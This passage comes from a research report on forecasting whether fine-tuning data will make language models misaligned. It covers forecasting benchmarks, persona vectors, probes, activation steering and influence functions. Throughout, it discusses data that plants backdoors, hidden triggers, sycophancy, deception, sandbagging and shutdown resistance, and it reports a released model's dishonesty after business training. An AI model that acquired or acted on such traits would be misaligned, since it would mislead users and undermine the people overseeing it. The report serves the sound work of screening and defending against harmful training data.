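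A developer could count such pairs before training, but without a known fault there is no obvious way to choose which ones to examine. If the responses also fell into 25,000 groups, there would be 625 million possible pairs, most of them harmless or intended. Deployment experience is even harder to screen because its chunks form by themselves, for example when the users of one feature happen to write in a similar style.

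### The business-skills training in Opus 4.7

The business-skills training that contributed to Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty, mentioned in the first section, shows that a side effect of useful training can reach a released model. The training also covered resistance to adversarial agents. Ye and colleagues call it a dataset, but Anthropic describes it as training and training environments, so the dishonesty may have come from rewards for the model's own actions as well as from any text it imitated.

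Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a retail business, the new model did not repeat the misaligned behavior of Opus 4.7. It also did worse at business, because scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated less effectively with other agents. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that removing the training also weakened the model in other adversarial situations, such as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Anthropic confirms that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust in those situations but does not attribute this to removing the training.

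The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since the two models may differ in other ways, but it illustrates the choice involved in screening a similar candidate. The training contributed to dishonesty, but rejecting it would also have meant giving up the useful skills it taught. Anthropic is now working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model honest.

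## Forecasting the effect by reading the data

A language model that reads a candidate can judge whether the content is acceptable, and can also try to predict how another model would behave after training on it. A developer could make such a forecast without a training run or access to the other model's weights.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works with a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a dataset and a failure mode, which is an unwanted behavior such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset would make the failure mode meaningfully more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

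Ten of the datasets each demonstrate one failure mode in one field, such as business advice that praises the user's bad ideas. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and GPT-5 kept those that showed the fault but would probably not be flagged by a safety reviewer. Six other datasets contain accurate answers about subjects such as astronomy and law. The remaining 16 come from two real collections of training data, and in most of them 10% to 50% of the examples are faulty.

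### When a failure mode has emerged

The behavior measure for each failure mode is a set of 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer is that this is an excellent strategy. The model answers every question 20 times, and its score is the share of misaligned answers.

Chen and colleagues say that a failure mode "emerged" if the score rose after training and the rise passed two tests. The significance test compares the scores question by question and requires a rise so consistent that it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 200 questions, even an average rise of 0.5 percentage points can pass, which is too small to matter in practice. The size test therefore requires the rise to exceed a threshold based on how much the same model drifts after harmless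 training:

threshold = average drift + K × standard deviation of the drift

The team measured this drift by training each model on the six accurate datasets. They chose K separately for each model so that at most about 5% of harmless results would exceed the threshold. For example, if harmless training raises a model's deception score by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2, the threshold is 1.0 points (0.4 + 2 × 0.3). A rise of 0.8 would not count, however consistent it is.

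The size test brings the label closer to the behavioral effect, which the first section defines by comparing two updates. Comparing the model before and after training would count changes that almost any training causes as effects of the dataset. The label is still the same for a rise of 2 points as for a rise of 40, and it depends on the choice of questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that measured rates of misalignment vary with the judge, the threshold and the prompts, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behavior. Measuring 16 failure modes separately reduces the risk of missing such a change, but multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open conversation.

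### Four signals and a formula

The best forecaster in the study combines four signals, none of which requires training the target model on the candidate:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often this failure mode emerged in earlier training runs | +0.96 |
| Coherence | How consistently and deliberately the dataset pushes toward this failure mode | −0.50 |
| Spillover | The dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode | +2.40 |
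| Susceptibility | How often the target model gives misaligned answers before training | −0.19 |

Two language models produce the coherence score. GPT-5 audits the dataset using tools for sampling and searching it. It reads roughly 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a report of at most 200 words. Its report on the business advice estimated that at least 98% of the responses validated the user's view, and it found no sign of a backdoor trigger. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report, a few examples and the definition of a failure mode, and gives a score from 0 to 100. The forecaster averages five such readings.

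Logistic regression, a standard method for turning a weighted sum into a probability, combines the signals:

score = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × spillover − 0.19 × susceptibility

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training data. If all four signals are average, the score is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If coherence and spillover are both one standard deviation higher, the score is −0.07 and the forecast is 48%.

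Coherence and spillover are almost the same signal (their correlation is 0.97), so their separate weights mean little. The negative weight on coherence is therefore not evidence that consistently bad data is safer. When the team removed coherence and refitted the formula, the forecasts were just as accurate. Spillover is useful because a dataset that causes one failure mode usually causes several.

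### How accurate the forecasts are

Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using nine datasets not used in the fitting. This resembles a developer's situation with a new model and new data. The failure mode emerged in 95 of the test's 426 questions, or 22%.

AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure mode emerged than to a random case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

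| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Formula with four signals | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 |
| Three frontier models, told how weaker models reacted to the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Base rate alone | 0.713 |
| Open model trained on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| Frontier models asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Target model forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |

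Frontier models did poorly when asked directly, even though they saw 100 training examples and a description of both tests. Showing more examples to two of the models did not help.

The formula's balanced accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no forecasts when half of the cases are positive, was 69.7%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the failure mode emerged, 0 if it did not), was 0.134. Lower is better, but this number looks more impressive than it is. Someone who knew only the overall rate and always forecast 22% would score

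0.22 × (1 − 0.22)² + 0.78 × (0 − 0.22)² ≈ 0.17

The formula therefore reduces the error of this uninformed forecast by only about a fifth.

The forecasts would be less useful where harmful data is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 batches are harmful, and the forecaster flags 70% of the harmful batches and 30% of the others. It flags 70 harmful batches and 2,970 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its warnings are correct. Rejecting every flagged batch would waste a lot of good data. The developer could instead run a more resource-intensive test on only the flagged batches. About 70% of the stream would skip that test, including 30 harmful batches.

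The base rate alone predicts better than every frontier model asked directly, because some failure modes emerge much more often than others. But a failure mode's base rate is the same for every dataset, so it cannot show which dataset is dangerous. When Chen and colleagues compared cases within a single failure mode, the base rate scored exactly 0.5. Adding susceptibility, which does not require reading the data, raised the score to 0.70. The full formula also uses a reading of the data, and it scored 0.79.

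The formula mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It captures little about how different models react to the same dataset, because only the susceptibility signal varies between models. Within a single dataset, adding that signal to the base rate raised the AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.84. The formula's accuracy also depends on which models and datasets are tested, with the AUROC ranging from 0.71 to 0.90 across 200 random splits of the data.

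A forecast probably costs a few dollars per dataset. Scoring 16 failure modes five times each takes 80 readings. If each reading uses 10,000 tokens at $5 per million, the readings cost $4, plus the cost of the auditor. This is comparable to the $10 a judge would cost for 1,000 conversations at the rate estimated in the previous section. Fitting the formula costs more, because it requires examples of what training actually did. Chen and colleagues used 154 combinations of model and dataset, although accuracy leveled off at about 1,000 questions, fewer than half of those available.

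### Filtering UltraChat

A developer might also use the forecasts to clean a dataset. In the method Chen and colleagues tested, the forecaster predicts which failure modes the dataset is likely to cause, and a classifier removes examples that show them. The process repeats until the forecast for every failure mode is no higher than it is for harmless data.

The forecasts helped the classifier detect faults it would otherwise have missed. In one mixture, a quarter of the examples showed sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The classifier found 2% of these without the forecasts and 21% with them, so it still missed most.

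The team then applied the method to 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of training conversations, all of which had already passed content moderation. It removed 244 of them. On the multiple-choice questions, each of four models trained on the remaining data showed a smaller rise in misaligned answers than after training on the full set. For three models, the team also tested the effect of removing 244 conversations at random. The table gives the average rise in misaligned answers over 15 failure modes, in percentage points:

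| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Removing random conversations worked better than filtering by the forecasts for GPT-4.1, but it doubled the rise for Qwen3.5-4B. There is no obvious reason why random deletion should make a model worse, so chance may explain changes as large as the filter's apparent benefit. Filtering helped more when there was more to remove. After the team replaced 10% of the conversations with sycophantic advice, filtering reduced the rise by 26% on one model and 59% on another.

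Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which one model holds long conversations with the model under test and another scores them from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior. Training on the unfiltered data raised the average score by 0.13, and training on the filtered data raised it by 0.09. The error bars overlap, so this is not clear evidence that filtering helped. In shorter conversations, of up to 10 turns instead of 30, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly worse than the one trained on the unfiltered data.

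Other work suggests that removing examples that visibly show a trait often has little effect. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee filtered a model's fine-tuning data to remove traits such as bold formatting, a liberal lean and the phrase "your feelings are valid", but most of the traits barely changed. If many ordinary-looking examples each contribute slightly to a trait, deleting the obvious ones leaves most of the cause in place.

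### Researchers and models as forecasters

Frontier models did much better in Ye and colleagues' study of datasets with surprising side effects, introduced in the first section. Each of the study's 6,575 datasets was built to produce one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting like a person from the 19th century. Twenty-one machine learning researchers predicted which of the eight behaviors a dataset would produce, making 168 predictions about 64 of the datasets. They could read all of a dataset's roughly 150 examples and spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same kind of prediction.

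The results depend on which answers count as correct:

| Correct answers | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the intended behavior | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any behavior the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |

Ye and colleagues originally planned to count a prediction as correct only if it named the behavior that the dataset was built to produce. A random guess among the eight options would then be right 12.5% of the time. After the study, they trained models on the 64 datasets again and found that every dataset caused at least one other behavior too. Predictions that named one of those behaviors were also correct, so the team began to count them. Under this rule, about four of the eight options are correct on average, which raises the chance level to 50%.

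The more generous rule makes it easier to score well without understanding the data. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so always predicting more resistance would have been right 67% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers were. GPT-5.6 Sol also earned most of its additional credit under this rule by predicting more resistance. Its 57% on the intended behavior, far above both chance and the researchers' 21%, is therefore better evidence that it can extract information from the data.

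This is consistent with the poor results of frontier models in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, because the tasks differ. Ye and colleagues included only datasets that had produced their intended behavior, and the forecaster had to identify that behavior. In the benchmark, the forecaster has to predict whether a particular failure mode will emerge, and in 78% of the test cases it did not. A developer screening new data has the same task as the forecaster in the benchmark, since most batches have no harmful effect worth reporting. Ye and colleagues included no harmless datasets, so their study gives no false alarm rate.

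Reading may also work worst on the data a developer most needs help with. The researchers scored 22 points above chance on the one-third of datasets that looked least like ordinary training data, but only 7 points above on the one-third that looked most like it.

### Transfer to other models and failure on retraining

If a dataset affects different models in the same way, a forecaster can use results from old models to predict its effect on new ones. Ye and colleagues built their datasets using Qwen3-1.7B and trained five other models on them. The intended behavior appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets. It appeared in Qwen3-14B, which is about eight times the size of Qwen3-1.7B, for 82%.

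Side effects that were hard to predict transferred to other models less often. The intended behavior appeared in all five other models 84% of the time when three language models had all identified it from the data, and 53% of the time when none of them had. Results from another model are therefore least reliable for side effects that are also hard to predict by reading the data.

These figures probably overstate how well the datasets' specific effects transfer. Ye and colleagues counted a behavior as transferred if it became significantly more common than in the untrained model. They later found that ordinary training data can also make some behaviors significantly more common, which is the problem Chen and colleagues' size test addresses. For a later release with 18 behaviors, Ye and colleagues therefore also required each dataset to have a clearly larger effect than random samples of ordinary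 data.

Some effects disappeared even when the model and the training method stayed the same. The team retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 datasets from the later release that had all passed the stricter test, and only 66% passed again. Scores from the two runs had a correlation of 0.96, and the effects that disappeared were mostly weak. Many of the datasets that failed the second time had probably passed the first time partly by luck. No forecaster could have reliably predicted such outcomes from the data, so it is better to forecast the average effect over several runs than whether one run will cross a threshold.

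Seemingly unimportant features of the data can also change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that became misaligned after narrow training and then seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Much of this recovery depended on the length of the responses. When the experimenters evened out the lengths but kept the meaning, the models could become misaligned again. A reader looking for harmful content would have little reason to check response length.

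### From datasets to single items

Both studies forecast the effects of whole datasets, but a developer may want to screen individual conversations. Suppose 1,000 faulty examples contribute equally and together raise a failure mode by 5 percentage points. Each one adds 0.005 points, a hundredth of the 0.5-point rise that Chen and colleagues consider too small to matter. A forecaster asked whether a single conversation would make a failure mode emerge could therefore answer no every time and almost always be right.

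Forecasting a batch with and without the conversation would not solve this problem. The auditor reads only 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples, so it has an 80% to 90% chance of missing the conversation. Even if the auditor did read it, one example would rarely change a 200-word summary of the batch. Any difference between the two forecasts would mostly come from random variation in what the auditor sampled and how the language models scored it.

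Ranking individual examples by how harmful they look can give a different order from ranking them by their effect on the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the advice, chosen in different ways, and retrained the model. Removing the examples that a harmfulness classifier rated worst made no significant difference. Removing those with the greatest influence, as estimated from gradients, lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing those with the least raised it to almost 55%.

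The classifier failed even though it could separate bad advice from good almost perfectly in a mixture of both, with an AUROC of 0.9998. It was much less able to tell which bad examples mattered most. Which examples mattered most also depended partly on the model being trained. Paulo and colleagues found that estimates of influence worked better for the model that had produced them than for other models. A forecaster that reads only the text would rank the examples the same way for every model, so it would miss these differences.

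## Predicting the effect from the model's activations

A developer can account for differences between models by examining how the model itself processes a candidate. When a language model processes text, each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Recording them usually takes one pass through the model and doesn't change its weights.

### Directions that stand for traits

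The activations for one token at one layer form a vector, which marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to traits such as flattery. Shifting the activations along the flattery direction while the model writes can make its responses more flattering. A developer can measure how far activations a lie along a direction v of length 1 by calculating the dot product v · a, called the projection. In a two-dimensional example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and a is (3, 4), the projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

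Anthropic introduced a way of finding these directions in 2025 and called them persona vectors. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, use it to find the direction for an "evil" trait:

1. They prompt a language model to answer a set of questions as an evil character, and again as one that is not evil.
2. A second model judges the answers, and they keep those that fit the instructions.
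3. The model under study reads both sets of answers while a program records its activations.
4. For each layer, they average the activations over all the tokens in each set of answers and subtract one average from the other:

v = average for evil answers − average for answers that are not evil

The subtraction removes much of what the two sets have in common, such as their subject matter.

Grant and colleagues also tested whether this vector matters during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on malicious answers and controlled whether the training signal pushed its activations forward or backward along the vector. As they had predicted, the model became more evil with one push and less evil with the other. But this push did not fully explain how either of two protective training methods kept the model from becoming evil, so a score along the vector probably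 misses part of what training does.

### Comparing a response with the model's own

A training response should push a model toward a trait only if it shows more of the trait than the model would have shown anyway. Anthropic's method therefore compares the training response with the model's own response to the same prompt:

projection difference = v · a(training response) − v · a(model's own response)

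Here a(…) is the activations averaged over a response. If the training response has a projection of 5 and the model's own response has 2, the difference is 3. For another candidate, the projections might be 5.2 and 4.8. The difference is then only 0.4, so training on that candidate should change the model less, even though its response shows slightly more of the trait.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found that the further training data moved a model's activations along the evil vector, the more evilly the model behaved. They measured the movement by comparing the model before and after training, so their result supports the idea behind the method but doesn't show that it can predict an update's effect. They describe the evidence as correlational.

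Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested the projection difference more directly and explained why it should work. Their own method, Concept Influence, estimates how training on an example z changes the projection of the model's activations on a test prompt. For one small gradient step, the change is roughly

−learning rate × (gradient of the projection) · (gradient of the loss on z)

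Both gradients cover all the weights that training can change. Concept Influence adds a correction for the curvature of the loss, taken from influence functions, which the next section explains. Kowal and colleagues get the projection difference from Concept Influence by dropping this correction, ignoring how the weights link the test prompt to the example, and replacing the remaining gradient with the difference between the two responses' activations. Leaving out the model's own response as well gives a simpler score, the vector filter, which is v · a(training response).

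The simpler scores are much faster. The costs below assume one graphics processor at $2 an hour, as in the earlier estimates:

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Approximate cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | $32 |
| Projection difference | 142 | $79 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | $645 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | $650 |

Most of the extra time for the projection difference goes into generating the model's own responses. The times for the last two methods don't include calculating the curvature correction, which takes a lot of computation and memory for large models.

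Kowal and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad: misaligned opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to math problems. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest or lowest, and retrained the model. Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The model's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, and about 10 after training on only the examples ranked most influential.

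The simpler scores beat influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. But on the math mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely and the projection difference became less reliable. This is a serious weakness for a screen, because someone reading the data is least likely to foresee side effects like wrong arithmetic making a model malicious.

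They also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The safety gain was small, but discarding 95% of the data did not reduce the model's measured ability.

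Kowal and colleagues define Concept Influence for a model that has already trained on the data. The projection difference and vector filter need only the original model, so a developer can calculate them before an update.

### Directions built from an observed fault

A developer can also build a direction from a fault that training has already caused, instead of from a description of a trait. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, does this for a fault in the open model OLMo 2 7B. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor. It then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response to each prompt more probable relative to the rejected one. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the request ended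 with "(no more than 50 words)".

The researchers found 150 prompts that showed this fault. For each prompt, they ran the responses from before and after DPO through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the "before" activations from the "after" activations. They averaged the 150 differences to get a probe, a direction representing the fault. For every pair in the DPO data, they calculated the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected responses, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused it.

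Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%, with a small loss of mathematical ability. Removing all pairs with responses from the worst four of the 20 language models that generated the data reduced it by 84%. When the researchers removed many pairs, choosing them with the probe reduced the behavior more than choosing them with a gradient-based method or a language model judge, but both alternatives worked better for the smallest removals. Once built, the probe took about 12 hours on one processor to rank all the data, which cost $30. The gradient-based method took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500.

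This probe could not have screened the original data, because the researchers built it from a fault that the data had already caused. But if a system updates repeatedly, a probe built after one bad update could help screen candidate data for the next.

Rosser and Lee's filtering experiments, described in the previous section, also used probes and scores based on activations. Their methods could find bad data in a simple test. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed half of the mixture and retrained:

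| How they chose what to remove | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 18.7% |
| At random | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during training | 6.1% |
| Probe | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 0.0% |

On the broad traits of an ordinary assistant, however, none of the methods generally did better than removing examples at random, except on refusal, which both the probe and the judge could reduce. Even deleting all the bold markup from the training data didn't make the model use bold in fewer of its answers. A model trained only on coding problems also picked up traits such as presenting both sides of an issue and leaning liberal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these traits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any training on an assistant's responses brings the persona out. Goodfire's success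 with OLMo 2 is consistent with the exception for refusal, since the fault there was a failure to refuse.

### Simulating an update with average activations

A score for each example doesn't show how much the whole dataset will change the model. The activation-based forecast mentioned in the section on screening by content tries to estimate this without training. Wang, Xu and colleagues call their method Manipulating Data Features. The untrained model reads the dataset, and a program records the activations for the last token of each example. The program averages these activations across examples, giving a vector h for each layer. The model then answers test prompts while the program adds a multiple of h to its activations:

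new activations = activations + α × h

The forecast is the behavior measure computed on these answers. The idea is that h contains traces of whatever the data would teach, and that adding h exaggerates those traces.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tried this on datasets with hidden preferences for an animal, a place or a politician. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favorite:

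| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but was much too low, at 22%, when the model actually named Reagan almost every time. The forecast for pandas with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was also too low, at 23.2% compared with an actual rate of 63.4%.

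The New York forecast was wrong about the overall change, but it arguably had the right sign for the behavioral effect as this report defines it. Training on normal data also made Qwen3-14B almost stop naming New York, lowering the rate to 0.8%. Compared with that update, the biased data raised the rate by 2.6 percentage points. The forecast missed the much larger drop caused by training itself.

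Even the good forecasts are less impressive than they look, because they depend on the multiplier α. The researchers tried values between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who hasn't trained the model can't tell which result is best. In one test with four Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.6% with α = 1, 17.6% with α = 2 and 0% with α = 3, when the model began to write repetitive nonsense.

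The safety tests give another reason to doubt the forecasts. For one harmless set of instructions, adding 2h raised the share of unsafe responses from 40.75% to 47.25%, but subtracting 2h also raised it, to 48%. Since both changes raised the share, disturbing the activations may itself be partly responsible. It can't be the whole explanation, because adding a random vector lowered the share to 35.7%. The forecasts also ranked the four safety datasets badly. The dataset with the highest forecast, 52.1%, had a share of 44.85% after training, which was lower than the result for secure code, whose forecast was only 45.05%.

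The datasets with hidden preferences were unusually easy to forecast because every example carried the bias, which is why four examples were enough to detect a rise for Reagan. If only 1% of the examples in a deployment stream were biased, the stream's average would differ from that of normal data by only 1% as much. Making up for this would take a multiplier about 100 times larger, far beyond the point where Qwen3-14B stopped writing coherently. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder to forecast and leave both mixtures and individual examples to future work.

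The method saves time. On one processor, the panda forecast took 449 seconds for Qwen3-14B, while training took 2,519 seconds. The gap was larger for Gemma-3-12b-it, where the forecast took 708 seconds and training took 7,371. At $2 an hour, though, the saving on Qwen3-14B is only about $1.15 per dataset. For a fine-tuning run this small, a developer could afford to train a copy and measure the actual result.

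### Listing what preference data would teach

Persona vectors and average activations help only if the developer already has a behavior to test. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead start from the data and list the behaviors it would reward. They run the activations of Llama-3.1-8B through a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. They then group features that tend to be active together into broader concepts.

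Next, they sort the preference data by the concepts that appear in either response, regardless of which response people or models preferred. Within each group, they measure how much more often a concept appears in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and compare this with the rest of the data:

Δ = average (preferred − rejected) inside the group − the same average outside it

For example, among pairs about dangerous requests, a refusal concept might appear in 20% of preferred responses and 50% of rejected ones, a difference of −0.3. If there is no difference in the rest of the data, Δ is −0.3, and training would probably make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. The comparison with the rest of the data matters because preferred responses may be longer and so contain more of every concept. To guard against chance findings, the researchers keep only results with the same sign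 in two separate halves of the data.

The researchers applied the audit to Dolci, a widely used public dataset, and then trained the model on it to see what changed. The predicted changes in concepts explained about 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the audit starts from a type of prompt and identifies which concepts the preferred responses contain. Its predictions explained 58% of the variation, perhaps because many of its groups make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures come from the model's responses to prompts in Dolci, so they don't show how well the audit predicts side effects on unrelated subjects.

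The audit found that part of Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer of them. It also found examples that reward flattering people who propose speculative physics, writing questionable fan fiction, adding links to answers on sensitive subjects, and recognizing which benchmark a question comes from. All four behaviors became more common after training, and the links were almost always invented.

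With such a list, a developer can admit a dataset while trying to block one of its lessons. Bhalla and colleagues had most success with reward shaping, which subtracts a multiple of a concept's score from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

To restore refusals, the researchers used the same approach in reverse, making refusal more rewarding. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

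Correcting one behavior often affected others. When the researchers tried to reduce a single kind of formatting, such as bold text or emoji, the model also used less of the other kinds. Of the four narrower behaviors, only the invented links fell by a statistically clear amount. Questionable fan fiction still increased after the researchers removed the examples that matched it. They found far more of it in data used at an earlier stage of training, so DPO may have strengthened something the model had already learned.

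### Access to the weights and a behavior to look for

All these methods require the developer to record activations from a copy of the model. A company that fine-tunes another company's model through an online service usually can't do this, and neither can an outside auditor without special access.

Most of the methods also need a named trait or an example of the fault. Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem, but someone must still recognize which of the listed concepts are harmful, and a behavior that matches none of the model's features won't appear on the list. Crosscoders, a related tool, look more promising. In their summary of the work, Kowal and colleagues say that crosscoder features can detect data that plants a backdoor, even if the people screening the data don't already know about the backdoor. Hidden triggers remain a problem for methods that measure activations on test prompts.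 When Su and colleagues trained models to act evil only after a trigger, the activations stayed near normal along the evil vector until the trigger appeared.

Even if a developer correctly identifies the trait that training will strengthen, a different trait may cause the trouble. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time and measured the effect on the others. The typical shift in another trait was about a quarter as large as the shift in the intended one. For instance, fine-tuning models on 50 examples of cooperative behavior raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations. A developer who scored those examples only for cooperation would have missed this increase.

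Hunter and colleagues also roughly forecast these shifts without using activations, by telling a model to show the trait and then measuring its other traits. The results had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the shifts after fine-tuning, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which had only descriptions of the experiment and the tests, reached about 0.35. The best predictor, at 0.71, was the result of the same fine-tuning on other models. The instructed model's results had a slightly lower correlation, 0.52, with the shifts after reinforcement learning.

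## Estimating the effect of one datum with influence functions

An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how its behavior would change if one example counted slightly more in training. It therefore accounts for how training would change the model's weights, which scores based on activations leave out. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) traces the idea to robust statistics in the 1970s. Researchers mostly use influence functions to explain trained models, but the same formula can score an example the model has never seen.

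### From an extra example to a change in behavior

Suppose a model has trained on n examples until its average loss can't fall any further. At this minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. A developer then adds a candidate z and trains the model to its new minimum. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, and L(z) is the loss on z. Four steps lead to the formula:

1. Adding z means minimizing the old average loss plus (1/n) × L(z). At the old weights, the first part has a gradient of zero and the second has a gradient of (1/n) ∇L(z), so the weights have to move.
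2. Call the movement Δ. As the weights move, the gradient of the old average loss grows from zero to about H Δ. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights change.
3. The weights stop where the two gradients cancel: H Δ + (1/n) ∇L(z) ≈ 0. Solving for the movement gives Δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z).
4. If f is a number that describes the model's behavior, a small movement Δ changes it by about ∇f · Δ.

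Together, these steps give

change in f ≈ −(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For a model with one weight, H is a single number, and multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing by that number. For a model with more weights, H is a matrix with one row and one column per weight, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

A model that estimates the average of 100 numbers can check the formula. Its only weight is w, and its loss on a number x is (w − x)², so training sets w to the mean, which is 0 here. The gradient of the loss on x is 2(w − x), and the curvature is 2. The candidate is the number 10, and f is w itself, so ∇f is 1. At w = 0 the gradient on the candidate is −20, and the formula gives

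−(1/100) × 1 × (−20 ÷ 2) = 0.10

The true new mean is 10 ÷ 101, or 0.099.

### Why the estimate fails for groups

If the developer adds fifty 10s instead of one, the formula predicts fifty times the effect, which would move the mean to 5.0. The true mean is 500 ÷ 150, or 3.33. The prediction is too high because the formula uses only the curvature of the original 100 numbers, which totals 200. The fifty new numbers add another 100, which makes the mean harder to move. Dividing their combined gradient of 1,000 by 300 instead of 200 gives the correct mean.

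The formula instead underestimates the effect of removing the same numbers. With all 150 numbers in the data, it predicts that removing one 10 lowers the mean by 0.044, so removing all fifty should lower it by 2.2, but the mean actually falls by 3.33. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note that the combined effect of related examples can be much larger than the sum of their individual effects. For example, if fifty documents state the same fact, a model may still be able to state it when any one of them is removed from the training data, but not when all fifty are.

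In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that the error from treating the effect as linear rose sharply as they removed a larger share of a small image classifier's training data.

Some effects in neural networks also appear only once the amount of data passes a threshold, which no sum of individual scores can reproduce. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, whereas adding up scores would predict 40% of the effect with 100. Adding up scores would also miss the combinations that Clarke and colleagues found, in which poisoned data had no visible effect alone but produced a working backdoor once clean data was added.

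### Scoring candidates before admission

The hardest part of the formula is applying H⁻¹. Doing this for each candidate's gradient would repeat the work millions of times, but the formula gives the same answer if the developer applies H⁻¹ to ∇f instead. The developer computes u = H⁻¹ ∇f once for each behavior, and then scores every candidate with

score of z = −(1/n) u · ∇L(z)

Each candidate therefore requires one gradient and one dot product. Grosse and colleagues call this order of computation one of the main advantages of influence functions over retraining.

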